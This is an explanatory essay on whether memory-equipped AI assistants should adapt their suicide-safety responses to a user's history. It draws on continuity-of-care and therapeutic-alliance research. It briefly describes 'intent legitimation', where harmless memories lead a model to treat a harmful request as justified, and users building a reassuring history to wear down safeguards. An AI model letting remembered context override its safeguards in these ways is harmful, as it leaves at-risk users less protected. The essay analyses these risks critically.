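# Should AI assistants with long-term memory adapt their safety behaviour to what they know of a user?

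## What an assistant remembers and how that could change its response to distress

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude answers messages using a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns it learned in training. The model works only from that training and the text it is given, so at first assistants started every conversation without any information from earlier ones. Many assistants now have long-term memory, which is stored information about a user that the assistant can use in later conversations. It may include the user's job, their children's names and how long they like answers to be, but also something personal they disclosed late one night.

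People often bring distress to AI assistants without having planned to. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes users who start with everyday queries and raise sensitive matters only after trust has built up. By then, an assistant with memory may hold months of material about them. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used language models for support. The interviewees found the models useful for mild to moderate distress but inadequate for crises. Someone in either state could send the same short message.

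Suppose three users send an assistant the same message: "I can't keep doing this." Ruth told the assistant last month that she had attempted suicide. Callum has written like this about his coursework most weeks this year. Ines has never used the assistant before. Should the assistant answer all three alike?

### How the memory works

Most memory systems select what to record, store it, retrieve it when it seems relevant, and give it to the model with the user's new message. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish memory from a long context window in their survey of the field, *Learning to Remember*. A long context window only lets a model read more text at once, while memory also requires deciding what to keep, when to update it and what to delete.

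When saving to memory, some systems follow a fixed rule and others let the model choose what to store. Users can often ask for something to be saved. Company policy matters as much as the mechanism. According to Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memories as a set of topics during the conversation, but it stores sensitive subjects, such as the user's health, only if the user turns on a setting. Unless Ruth had done so, Claude would probably never store her disclosure.

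An assistant's memory system merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and condenses old material, and condensing can lose details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes how each round of summarising drops details that came up rarely, so a critical instruction from the first day may survive one round and be gone by the third. A single disclosure among several hundred chats about recipes and spreadsheets could be lost in the same way. Dates also matter, because a suicide attempt last month and one nine years ago call for different replies. For this reason, the assistant that Min and colleagues built for their experiments attached a date to every entry.

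Retrieval can fail even when the record is sound. Du points out that the user's latest message is often a poor search query. Answering "Why did that crash?" requires the log from two sessions ago, but the most similar sentence in the store may be about something else. "I can't keep doing this" shares few words with an account of a suicide attempt, so a search for similar text might well return Ruth's complaints about her commute instead. An assistant also may not search every time. *Memory in ChatGPT*, another OpenAI help page, says that ChatGPT searches a user's history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer.

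Finally, the system puts what it has found into the context window. Min and colleagues, who modelled their design on reverse-engineered accounts of commercial chatbots, allowed 6,144 tokens (words or fragments of words) for this. Their system inserted a core profile of the user first, then summaries of past sessions, then notes on particular topics, and labelled all of it as background so that the model would not treat it as a new message. Including the information does not guarantee that the model will use it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of personalised models, tests whether a model can identify a preference that the user expressed in earlier sessions and, separately, whether it applies that preference.

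Du writes the whole process as a pair of equations. The first, without its time subscripts, is

*a* = π(*x*, *R*(*M*, *x*), *g*)

Here *x* is the user's message, *M* the memory store, *R* the retrieval step, *g* the assistant's current goals, π the model and *a* the response. The second equation updates *M* from the message, the response and any feedback that follows. Ruth, Callum and Ines send the same *x* but have different *M*, and the dispute is over how much *a* should differ as a result. The update also matters because a bad entry can distort many later replies. If the system once records that Callum "exaggerates about coursework", each untroubled exchange that follows will seem to confirm it.

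"Memory" also covers several kinds of record. Saved facts are short separate entries, such as "is in the second year of a nursing degree". ChatGPT keeps them apart from the chats they came from, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the fact. Conversation summaries condense many chats into one running account, which the system revises over time. Searchable past chats are the conversations themselves, from which the assistant can pull passages when they seem useful; Claude offers this search only on paid plans. Safety records are separate from all of these and have no everyday use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced the company's version, the safety summary, which is a short, temporary note on earlier safety-relevant context that ChatGPT uses only when a serious concern arises.

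User settings control some of these records more than others. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops personalisation, but OpenAI still allows limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, and the same is true of temporary chats. Ruth could therefore switch memory off and still receive a reply that reflects what she disclosed last month. With Claude's default settings, she could leave memory on and tell the assistant everything, yet the next conversation could start without that information.

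### Four ways the response could change

Safety behaviour is what an assistant does to prevent harm. OpenAI's examples include de-escalating, refusing harmful details, redirecting the user towards safer alternatives, providing crisis resources, and connecting people with someone they trust. Asking about risk is another example. The assistant first has to notice that something may be wrong. In a revision to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asks for closer attention to indirect signals of self-harm or suicide risk. A message such as "I can't keep doing this" is at most an indirect signal of that risk.

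History-aware adaptation means changing safety behaviour because of what the assistant remembers about a particular user. Ines is the point of comparison because the assistant has only her message to go on. A careful reply might acknowledge that things sound hard, and ask what has become too much and whether she is having thoughts of suicide.

Tightening means being more cautious than that. With Ruth, the assistant might start by asking whether she is safe tonight and give her a crisis line without waiting for her answer. It could also be more cautious in other conversations. If Ruth asks two days later how much of a common medicine is too much, the assistant might withhold the figure and ask how she is, but it would treat the same question from Ines as an ordinary one.

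An assistant could also loosen its safety behaviour because of what it remembers. With Callum, it might skip the question about suicide and go straight to the essay due on Friday. Most weeks that would suit him, but in a week when he meant something else, the assistant would not have asked about suicide. Loosening also applies to risky requests, where a remembered job or hobby can make an assistant readier to comply. It includes intent legitimation, a failure in which harmless memories lead a model to treat a harmful request as justified.

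An assistant can also keep the same level of caution, refusing, asking and offering the same things, but change the wording, order and timing of its support. It asks Ruth everything it would ask Ines, but in the short, plain sentences Ruth prefers and without making her explain again what happened last month. It leaves talk of long-term plans for a calmer day. It also asks Callum the question about suicide, and mentions the essay by name.

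An assistant's response can involve other people to different degrees. In the mildest case, the assistant remembers that Ruth once named her sister as the person she calls, and suggests calling her. It could also offer to help write the message. In the most extreme case, the company that runs the assistant alerts an emergency contact or the emergency services, possibly without Ruth's agreement. This kind of adaptation needs separate treatment because it brings in somebody outside the conversation, and Ruth cannot take the information back once another person has it.

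The same history can support opposite responses. Suppose Ruth has said that crisis-line numbers make her feel brushed off. An assistant that adapts its manner of support to her would have reason to leave the number out of its first reply, while one that becomes more cautious because of what it knows would have reason to include it. A general policy of "using what the assistant knows" does not settle which it should do.

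### The argument for adapting

The case for history-aware adaptation rests on four premises:

1. A person's history helps a helper to read that person's distress.
2. People in distress do better with a helper who knows them.
3. An assistant's memory supplies whatever does the work in those relationships.
4. The gains from using that memory exceed the costs.

The first premise, as OpenAI argues, is that an ambiguous request may mean something very different when read alongside earlier signs of distress. The idea goes back at least to August 2025, when OpenAI said it wanted a user who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another to still get an appropriate response.

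The second premise is about outcomes, and the natural source of evidence is research on patients and the people who treat them. The third applies that evidence to software. A patient who has seen one doctor for ten years has informational continuity, because the doctor has the record of past events, and relational continuity, because it is the same doctor. An assistant can hold a record, but it is unclear whether it can offer anything like relational continuity, and Min and colleagues caution that "memory is not the same as therapeutic continuity". The fourth premise is about how any remaining benefit compares with the risks of dependence on the assistant, manipulation, loss of privacy and error.

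Not every adaptation depends on all four premises. Tightening safeguards for Ruth requires the first and fourth. Her past has to be evidence about her present risk, and acting on it has to do more good than harm. This would make sense even if nobody benefited from being known. Loosening safeguards for Callum requires the same two premises, but a stronger version of the first, since his history must be good enough evidence that nothing is wrong this time. Changes of manner depend mainly on the second and third. The fourth premise could hold for one kind of adaptation and fail for another, so there may be no single answer to whether assistants should adapt.

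Developers have already moved some way towards judgement in context. An Anthropic spokesperson argued, in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), that models facing new situations should apply broad principles "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, similarly calls for good judgement in situations that a model's instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a subsection headed "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. These statements describe intended behaviour, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, points to OpenAI's admission that its deployed models do not yet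 fully reflect the Spec.

### The case for uniform rules

The opposing view holds that Ruth, Callum and Ines should get the same safety behaviour when they send the same message. Its defenders object to letting what the assistant remembers about a user set the level of protection. They can still want the assistant to respond to what a user says next. If Callum replies that he is thinking of ending his life, it should respond to that as it would for anybody.

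Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its models, generally favours contextual judgement but acknowledges the advantages of clear rules. Rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to identify, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. These advantages also apply to assistants with memory. Under a uniform rule, Ruth can know before she types what the assistant will do, and nobody can talk it out of a safeguard by building up a reassuring history over several weeks.

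A reply that depends only on the current conversation is also easier to test. An auditor can open a fresh account, send the message and check the reply. If the reply also depends on memory, the auditor has to send the same message against many different histories, which can take a lot of work. To examine one assistant on three types of crisis, Min and colleagues ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each, starting from the chat logs of 22 people. They also cite reviews which found that single-turn and single-session evaluations dominate research on AI-assisted mental health care, so most of the existing evidence concerns an assistant meeting someone like Ines.

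Two people in the same danger should have the same protection. Memory makes that harder to ensure because what an assistant remembers depends on things unrelated to danger, such as which plan a person pays for, whether they opted in to storing health topics, and how long they have had the account. Assistants can also treat users unequally when their histories are the same. In simulations by Min and colleagues, users who wrote in an upset tone received advice in 65% of the assistant's turns, compared with 69% to 73% for other tones. The difference is small and the users were simulated, but it came from writing style alone, and a long personal record gives an assistant many more details to react to.

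Supporters of adaptation can answer that treating everyone identically doesn't protect everyone equally, since a reply suited to the average stranger may do too little for Ruth. Defenders of uniform rules can reply that the standard should be raised for everyone until it is high enough for her. But then the assistant would ask Callum about suicide most weeks, and he might stop telling it when he is struggling. A more moderate version of the uniform view allows some adaptation but requires persistent safeguards, meaning protections that apply to every user however well the assistant knows them. The assistant could then be more cautious with Ruth and change its tone with Callum, as long as it did at least as much to protect each of them as it would for Ines.

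## Continuity of care and what it shows

The idea that people in distress do better with a helper who knows them comes largely from medicine, where researchers study it as continuity of care. They distinguish informational, relational and management continuity. In management continuity, services coordinate treatment and adjust it as the patient's needs change.

Suppose Ruth went to hospital after her suicide attempt. She had informational continuity if the doctor on duty could read the notes of her general practitioner (GP, or family doctor). She had management continuity if the hospital told her GP what had happened and somebody booked a follow-up. She had relational continuity if the GP she saw the next week had been treating her for years.

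An assistant's memory can supply patchy informational continuity. It could also supply a little management continuity by recalling that a user has an appointment on Thursday and asking on Friday how it went. But a general-purpose assistant normally has no access to her medical notes, and her clinic does not expect to hear from it.

It is less clear how relational continuity applies to an AI assistant. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) describes how, with repeated contact, patients come to trust the doctor and are more likely to take what the doctor prescribes. Doctors learn more about the patient, feel more responsible for them, and can compare how the patient seems today with how they normally look and behave. An assistant with memory could make a version of that comparison from text, for instance by noticing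 that Ruth's messages have become shorter and arrive later at night, but it is not accountable for her care as a GP is. Whether trust in a machine has the same effects as trust in a doctor is a question for research on therapeutic alliance.

Most studies of continuity measure none of this directly. They count visits. The simplest measure, the Usual Provider of Care index, is the share of a patient's consultations that were with the doctor they saw most:

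UPC = *n*<sub>max</sub> / *N*

Here *N* is the total number of consultations. The Bice–Boxerman index also takes account of how many different doctors the patient saw, with *n*<sub>i</sub> as the number of consultations with doctor *i*:

BB = (Σ*n*<sub>i</sub>² − *N*) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

A patient who saw one doctor seven times and a second doctor three times scores 0.70 on the Usual Provider index and 0.53 on Bice–Boxerman. If three different doctors had covered the other three visits, the Usual Provider score would stay at 0.70 and the Bice–Boxerman score would fall to 0.47.

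Neither index measures what the doctor knew. Doctors in the same practice usually share one set of notes, so patients with low scores may have had much the same informational continuity as patients with high scores. If patients with high scores do better, the record alone probably does not explain the difference. This matters for assistants because their memory mainly provides a record.

### The large observational studies

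Engström and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of ordinary general practice populations in nine countries, covering more than 15 million patients. Higher continuity with a GP was associated with 10–15% lower premature mortality, a 10–15% lower risk of hospital admission and a 10–20% lower risk of emergency department visits. They rated the certainty of all three findings as moderate on GRADE, a standard scale that runs from very low to high. Sixteen studies favoured continuity and two found no association.

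The most striking figures come from Norway, where researchers compared patients who had been with their GP for a year with those who had stayed longer. Patients who had stayed for two or three years had 8% lower odds of dying (an odds ratio of 0.92). The odds ratio fell gradually as relationships lengthened, reaching 0.75 after more than 15 years. One would expect this pattern if continuity were doing some good, but also if the healthiest people were the most likely to stay in one place for 15 years.

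The evidence on serious mental illness is closer to Ruth's situation but much weaker. In *Relational continuity may give better clinical outcomes*, Engström, Hansson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 17 studies with about 300,000 patients, most of whom had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression. They concluded that higher relational continuity may prevent some premature deaths and suicides, reduce emergency visits and improve quality of life. But they rated the certainty as low or very low for every outcome, and could draw no reliable conclusion about symptoms, hospital admissions, costs or adherence to medication. None of the results suggested harm.

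Some of these studies did not measure an ordinary relationship between patient and clinician. A 2005 register study by Desai and colleagues, which the review includes, examined suicide among 121,933 patients of the US veterans' health system. It divided the six months after discharge from hospital into three two-month periods and scored continuity by counting those in which the patient had at least two outpatient visits for their main diagnosis. A patient who saw six different clinicians in six months could get the top score. Any benefit in that study is therefore evidence for regular appointments, but little evidence that being known by a clinician helps.

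### Who keeps the same doctor

In these studies, patients and their circumstances determined who kept the same doctor, not the researchers. Someone with a steady job, a settled home and manageable health tends to stay on one GP's list. Someone who loses their home or goes to prison has to start again elsewhere, and people in those situations die younger for reasons that have nothing to do with their GP. This is confounding, where a third factor, in this case stability, affects both continuity and survival and makes one look like the cause of the other. The problem is probably worse in serious mental illness, because the illness itself can make a person lose their job, their housing and their contact with services.

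A practice that keeps its doctors for decades may also have better staffing and organisation. Causation can also run backwards, since a patient whose health is failing may take whichever doctor is free, which lowers their continuity score shortly before they die. All 18 studies in the general practice review adjusted for some measure of health and for social background, and eight measured continuity before the period in which they counted outcomes. Those precautions help, but a list of chronic diagnoses does not show whether a patient has a friend who would drive them to hospital.

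Findings on continuity of care depend heavily on which patients researchers compare, as a Finnish cohort shows. Mellanen, Kauppila and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity of care and mortality in patients with type 2 diabetes*, followed 11,020 people aged 60 or over in the city of Vantaa. Most researchers who use continuity indices leave out patients with few appointments, but this team included them. Patients with no GP appointments died at 2.46 times the rate expected from the general population, and those with one appointment at 3.55 times. The team divided the remaining patients into four groups by how consistently they saw the same GP, and the ratios from the least consistent group to the most were 1.15, 0.97, 0.92 and 1.21.

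On these figures, having some ongoing care mattered far more than having it from one person, and the patients who saw the same GP most consistently did no better than those who switched most. Mellanen and colleagues suggest that severe or complicated diabetes may explain the rise among patients with the most continuity, because it could bring people back to the same GP repeatedly. The large gap between ongoing care and none also needs caution, because the team counted appointments over the same years as deaths. A patient who died in the first few months had little time to make a second appointment.

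### Trials after self-harm and failed therapy

A randomised trial assigns care by chance, so both groups should include people with settled and unsettled lives. Only a few trials bear on continuity of care for people at risk of suicide. A 1987 trial by Torhorst and colleagues comes nearest to isolating the effect of the relationship between patient and clinician. All the patients had gone to hospital after poisoning themselves. Half were assigned to aftercare with the clinician who had assessed them there, and half to aftercare with someone new.

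*Deliberate self harm* (Hawton, Arensman and colleagues, 1998) reviewed results showing that 71% of patients who kept their clinician came to at least one outpatient session, compared with 47% of the others. But the patients who kept their clinician were also more likely to harm themselves again, with an odds ratio of 3.70.

There are good reasons not to rely on that number. It rests on 12 patients out of 68 against 4 out of 73, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.13 to 12.09. Despite the randomisation, more of the patients who kept their clinician had risk factors for repeating self-harm. Hawton, Townsend and colleagues (2009), in *Psychosocial and pharmacological treatments for deliberate self harm*, could not establish whether staff had been able to foresee which group the next patient would join. They also warn that treatment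 can change how willing people are to go to hospital after harming themselves, which would distort any count based on hospital records. Later reviewers, with data on 136 patients, no longer found a significant difference and rated the evidence as very low in quality. The patients who kept their clinician had also known them only since the hospital assessment.

A larger study, of 500 patients who had poisoned themselves, does not support continuity of care any more clearly. In *An Empirical Study of Different Aftercare Strategies for Patients who Attempted Suicide*, Moller and Burk combined continuity with efforts to motivate patients to attend. This prevented no more repeat attempts than referral to special suicide services did.

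Even so, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence favours continuity after self-harm. *New guidance for self-harm* reports that the institute's guideline recommends aftercare within 48 hours if the clinician still has concerns about safety, with the same professional providing it if possible. The 1987 attendance figures are one reason to agree, since patients have to attend aftercare to benefit from it.

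In *Effect of Systematic Follow-Up by General Practitioners after Deliberate Self-Poisoning*, a Norwegian trial, Grimholt, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015) compared 78 patients who had follow-up from their own GP with 98 who had usual care. The GPs in the follow-up group received a short guideline, contacted the patient, offered an appointment within a week of discharge if they could, and then saw the patient regularly for six months. Suicidal ideation, depression and hopelessness did not differ significantly between the groups, but 39.5% of the follow-up group reported poisoning themselves again, against 15.8% of the controls.

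Those percentages come from the patients who returned questionnaires (15 of 38 and 9 of 57). Hospital records show no such difference, with 13.3% of each group readmitted for self-poisoning. One patient in each group died by suicide. Grimholt and colleagues consider the hospital figures more reliable and want the self-reported difference replicated before anyone tries to explain it. The finding on suicidal ideation is just as uncertain, because only six patients in one group and seven in the other had complete scores at all three time points. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

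The groups may not have been fully comparable either. Grimholt, Jacobsen and colleagues (2015) report in a companion paper, *Structured follow-up by general practitioners after deliberate self-poisoning*, that they randomised 101 patients to each group and then excluded 26 whose GPs would not take part. Judging by the final numbers, 23 of the 26 came from the follow-up group. Such uneven exclusions can undo the balance that randomisation creates, although *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* (Younesi, Haas and colleagues, 2025) rated the trial at low risk of bias.

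A more basic limit on what the trial shows about familiarity is that the controls also had their own GPs. They averaged 4.5 consultations in the six months, compared with 6.7 in the follow-up group. The trial therefore tested extra, scheduled contact with a doctor whom both groups already had. Patients liked the extra contact, but it did not make them measurably safer. In the follow-up group, 93% were satisfied with the time their GP took to listen to their personal problems, compared with 59% of controls.

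The companion paper also has figures on what patients tell their existing doctor. Just over a quarter of patients had been having thoughts of self-harm when they last saw their GP before the overdose. Of the 37 who answered a further question, 20 had mentioned those thoughts to the GP.

*General practice based intervention to prevent repeat episodes of deliberate self harm* (Bennewith, Stocks and colleagues, 2002) reports a far larger trial in the west of England, covering 98 practices and 1,932 patients who had gone to an emergency department after harming themselves. In half of the practices, GPs received guidelines and a letter they could send to invite the patient in. Over the next 12 months, repeat self-harm was no less common in those practices than in the others (odds ratio 1.17, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.47). The letter may have changed too little to have an effect. GPs sent it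 to only 58% of the patients on whom they reported, and nearly 60% of patients in both groups saw their GP within six weeks anyway.

Bennewith's team had also planned to compare patients with and without earlier recorded self-harm. The odds ratio for repeating self-harm was 0.57 among patients with a history, meaning fewer repeated, and 1.32 among those without one, meaning more did. Taken at face value, the same invitation protected patients with a history and harmed those without one, which would be a direct argument for adapting safety behaviour to a user's history.

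This result is too weak to rely on heavily. The records of earlier self-harm went back two and a half years for the Bristol hospitals but only 14 weeks for the one in Bath, although leaving out the Bath patients hardly changed the result. An earlier trial of a card that gave patients open access to psychiatric help in a crisis had found the reverse, with less benefit for people with a history of self-harm. The Norwegian results do not fit either, because more than half of those patients had been in hospital for self-harm before and the extra follow-up did not help them. Younesi and colleagues rated the English trial as having a high risk of bias. To explain the result, Bennewith and colleagues suggest that patients who received better care than they had after an earlier episode may have become readier to turn to their GP in the next crisis, but they still ask for replication.

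Outside self-harm, *A randomized controlled trial testing the effects of sequential psychotherapy in depression* (Miggiels, ten Klooster and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when patients stop seeing a therapist who knows them. It followed 163 people in the Netherlands whose depression had not responded to 16 sessions of therapy. A third continued with the same therapist, a third moved to a new one, and a third changed both therapist and method. After up to 16 more sessions, all three groups had improved modestly, with no significant difference between them.

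If a therapist's knowledge of the patient mattered a great deal, patients who started again with a stranger should have done worse. But therapy had not yet helped any of these patients, and for some the relationship with their therapist may have been part of the problem. A trial among people who were doing well with their therapist might have a different result. With about 54 patients in each group, this trial could also have missed a small advantage for any of the three options.

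### Familiarity and missed diagnosis

A doctor who knows a patient well might miss something that a stranger would catch. In their review of general practice, Engström and colleagues suggest that greater empathy could make a GP reluctant to bring up difficult topics, which may delay a diagnosis, but they give no data for this. Finnish patients who saw one GP almost exclusively had higher mortality, which is consistent with the idea, but a simpler explanation is that they were sicker. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare how long a new illness goes unrecognised when the GP has known the patient for years and when the GP is new, among patients with similar symptoms and similar access to appointments.

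Knowing a patient well could help a doctor notice a change or lead her to miss it. Suppose Callum's GP has seen him anxious before every set of exams. Because she knows what that looks like, she may realise that this time he has also stopped sleeping and seeing his friends. Or she may put the new symptoms down to exams too. The trials and cohort studies don't show which happens more often.

### What carries over to an assistant

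The best evidence for continuity concerns human doctors, general populations and relationships that last for years. No assistant has had a memory for anything like 15 years. A general-purpose assistant also does not examine its users, prescribe for them or refer them to specialists, and some of the lower mortality may result from those actions. Some may also result from the doctor's knowledge of the patient, which a good memory could partly reproduce, but the studies do not separate the two. A trial could do so by assigning patients to a familiar clinician, a new clinician with the full record, or a new clinician with almost none. If patients did as well with the new clinician who had the full record as with the familiar one, the case for machine memory would be much stronger.

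Until then, informational continuity is the part of continuity of care that most clearly applies to AI assistants, and its benefits are modest, such as sparing Ruth from telling her story again. Whether her history also justifies more caution depends on how well past attempts predict present danger, which continuity research does not measure. The subgroup result from the west of England is a reason to investigate whether people with different histories need different responses, but it does not show what those responses should be.

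None of this research supports relaxing safety behaviour for a familiar user, because no trial tested whether a clinician could safely do less for a patient because they knew them. The follow-up trials added contact, and the others changed who provided the care. If an assistant stopped asking Callum about suicide because he writes like this most weeks, it would be doing something these trials didn't test.

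The Norwegian satisfaction figures are also a reason for caution about judging an assistant with memory by how much its users like it. Patients were far happier than controls with the time their GP gave them, but the two groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts or hospital readmissions. User ratings are easy to collect and could likewise rise after a company adds memory to its assistant, but that would not show that users were safer.

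Perhaps the most promising use of an assistant's memory is to support the continuity that Ruth already has with people. If it remembers that she sees her GP on Thursday, it can encourage her to keep the appointment and help her write down what she wants to say. That can include the thoughts that nearly half of the Norwegian patients who had them did not mention to their own doctor.

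## Therapeutic alliance, with people and with machines

Some trials compare patients who keep the same clinician with patients who change. Psychotherapy researchers also measure how well a therapist and client work together, which they call the therapeutic alliance. An assistant cannot have been a user's GP for ten years, but the user might still come to feel that it understands them and is helping with the right problem.

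The idea of a therapeutic alliance began in psychoanalysis. From 1976 the psychologist Edward Bordin developed a version meant to apply to every kind of therapy. It has three parts: client and therapist agree on the goals of the therapy, agree on the tasks meant to achieve them, and have a bond. Suppose Ruth starts seeing a therapist after her suicide attempt. They might agree that the goal is for her to get through bad nights safely, and that her task is to keep a diary of what sets those nights off. The bond lets her admit, two weeks later, that she hasn't written a word in it. She could have one part without the others, for instance if she is very fond of her therapist but thinks the diary is a waste of time.

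Researchers usually measure alliance with a questionnaire, the Working Alliance Inventory. *CARE* (2026), a study that uses language models to estimate alliance from counselling transcripts, describes the questionnaire's widely used short form. The client rates 12 items, four for each of Bordin's parts, from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and the counsellor can fill in an almost identical version. *Therapeutic alliance and suicidal ideation in brief cognitive behavioral therapy for outpatients* (Melzer, Forkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for each part: "My therapist and I collaborate on setting goals for my therapy" for goals, "I believe my therapist likes me" for the bond, and an item about whether the therapy gives the client new ways of looking at the problem for tasks.

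Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, counted 39 measures of alliance in the studies they reviewed. The best-established ones share less than half their variance, so two studies of "alliance" may be measuring rather different things.

### How far alliance predicts recovery

That review combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients, published between 1978 and 2017. Patients with a stronger alliance tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of *r* = 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299). Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that alliance accounts for statistically:

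*r*² = 0.278² ≈ 0.077

The strength of the alliance between patient and therapist is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance would have an above-average outcome, compared with 41% of those with a below-average one. The relationship is modest but unusually consistent, since only 2% of the effects were in the opposite direction. In 23 studies of therapy over the internet, the correlation was almost the same, at 0.275, so the relationship apparently doesn't depend on meeting in person.

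As with continuity of care, confounding could explain the correlation, since people with milder problems may both get on better with their therapist and recover faster. Improvement could also come first, if patients think more highly of their therapist once they start sleeping again.

In *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (2020), Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues tested whether confounding explained the correlation between alliance and outcome. They collected 60 samples, with 6,061 participants, in which researchers had recorded patients' characteristics at intake or other aspects of the treatment, such as how competently the therapist delivered it. The correlation stayed between 0.23 and 0.31 with or without adjustment for these factors, though researchers may not have measured patients' general readiness to trust people.

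Finding out whether improvement comes first requires ratings from many sessions. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, obtained them for 5,350 patients in 17 datasets and analysed the first seven sessions. They compared each patient with that patient's own average. In simplified form, their model is

*S*<sub>t+1</sub> = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>t</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>*S*<sub>t</sub> + error

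Here *A*<sub>t</sub> is the patient's rating of the alliance after session *t*, *S*<sub>t</sub> is their symptoms at the start of that session, and *S*<sub>t+1</sub> is their symptoms at the start of the next one. The equation includes *S*<sub>t</sub> because the patient may already have been feeling better that week. The team estimated β<sub>1</sub> at −0.065, which means that when a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms a week later were 0.065 standard deviations lower.

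The effect of symptoms on alliance looked larger. Patients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower at the end of the session (coefficient −0.148). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because patients rated the alliance about 50 minutes after their symptoms, but rated their symptoms again about a week later. Patients also supplied both ratings themselves. Still, the results suggest that alliance and symptoms each improve the other, and that the week-to-week effect of alliance on symptoms is small. That effect was even smaller in patients with more severe symptoms, which is discouraging if we hope a good relationship with a helper will carry a person through a crisis.

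Alliance may work partly by getting people to do difficult things. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder includes exercises in which patients face what they fear, and many are reluctant to do them. A review, *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, describes three analyses, two of them with overlapping patients, in which the effect of alliance on symptoms was entirely explained by how well patients kept to these exercises. However, the recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no effect of alliance on symptoms.

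A bad alliance could also make treatment harmful. Goldsmith, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful*, reanalysed a trial in which 308 people received cognitive behavioural therapy, supportive counselling or neither, on top of routine care. People who form good alliances might have done well without therapy, so the team used a statistical method designed to isolate the causal effect of treatment. They concluded that the treatments could help or harm, depending on the alliance. More supportive conversation may therefore not always be harmless.

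### People at risk of suicide

Most of this research concerns depression, anxiety and similar problems. *The relationship between the therapeutic alliance in psychotherapy and suicidal experiences* (Huggett, Gooding and colleagues, 2022) found only 19 studies that analysed alliance together with suicidal thoughts or attempts, with between 4 and 633 participants each. The review found no clear link between suicidal experiences before therapy and the strength of the alliance that developed. But patients who reported a strong alliance early in therapy tended to have fewer suicidal thoughts and attempts later.

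The studies were too different to combine into a single estimate, and another 23 measured both things without analysing how they were related. Huggett and colleagues also excluded self-guided programmes and apps with no human therapist, so their findings apply only to alliances with people.

Melzer's team looked for the same pattern among 643 outpatients at a German clinic, who received 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy for their main diagnosis. Patients rated the alliance after the fourth session. Those with more suicidal thoughts at the start of treatment gave slightly lower ratings (a correlation of −0.14), but the difference disappeared once the team adjusted for depression, age, gender and past attempts. The alliance did not predict change in suicidal thoughts by the end of treatment, even among the 273 patients who had such thoughts at the start.

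This is a larger sample than any in the earlier review, but few of the patients were severely suicidal and only one attempted suicide during treatment. The analysis also leaves out most of the people who began, since only 643 of the 1,667 patients who completed the first assessment completed the one after session 12. If a poor alliance drove a suicidal patient to leave after five sessions, the results would not show it. Alliance may help to reduce suicidal thoughts in some treatments and settings, but the evidence is too weak to base a safety policy on it with confidence.

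Both teams found that people with a suicidal history can form as good an alliance with a new therapist as anyone else. On this evidence, Ruth's past is no reason to expect that seeing a new therapist will go badly, though she may dread starting again with a stranger, and an assistant that already knows her story could seem the easier choice.

A good alliance does not guarantee candour either. Flückiger and colleagues note that patients who see themselves as "too friendly" may report strong alliances out of politeness and be slower to report trouble in the relationship. If Callum were always warm and grateful towards the assistant, that would be weak evidence that he would tell it if he were planning to harm himself, and so a weak reason for it to stop asking about self-harm.

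### What people report about chatbots

Users give some mental health chatbots alliance scores close to those that patients give therapists. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026), Clare, a chatbot that uses a language model to offer support by phone and text, averaged 3.76 out of 5. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot Ash averaged 3.96 after six weeks, with 4.09 for bond, 3.97 for goals and 3.81 for tasks. Patients in the German clinic gave their therapists an average of 47.7 out of 60 at session four, or 3.98 out of 5 per item.

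The comparison is rough because the studies involved different people with different expectations, and many who disliked a chatbot had stopped using it. Of 348 people who actively used Clare, 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and 21 for the eight-week one. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, took part in the study of its own product. Both studies excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, so their scores do not show how someone in Ruth's position would relate to a chatbot.

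Ash users who gave higher alliance scores at week two tended to have fewer symptoms at week six. Alliance scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in depression scores and 11% in anxiety scores, close to the 8% for human therapists. But the same doubt about cause and effect applies, because people who already felt better by week two may have rated the chatbot highly for that reason, and the study had no control group. The average score was good, but Hull and colleagues classed 57% of the participants as not responding.

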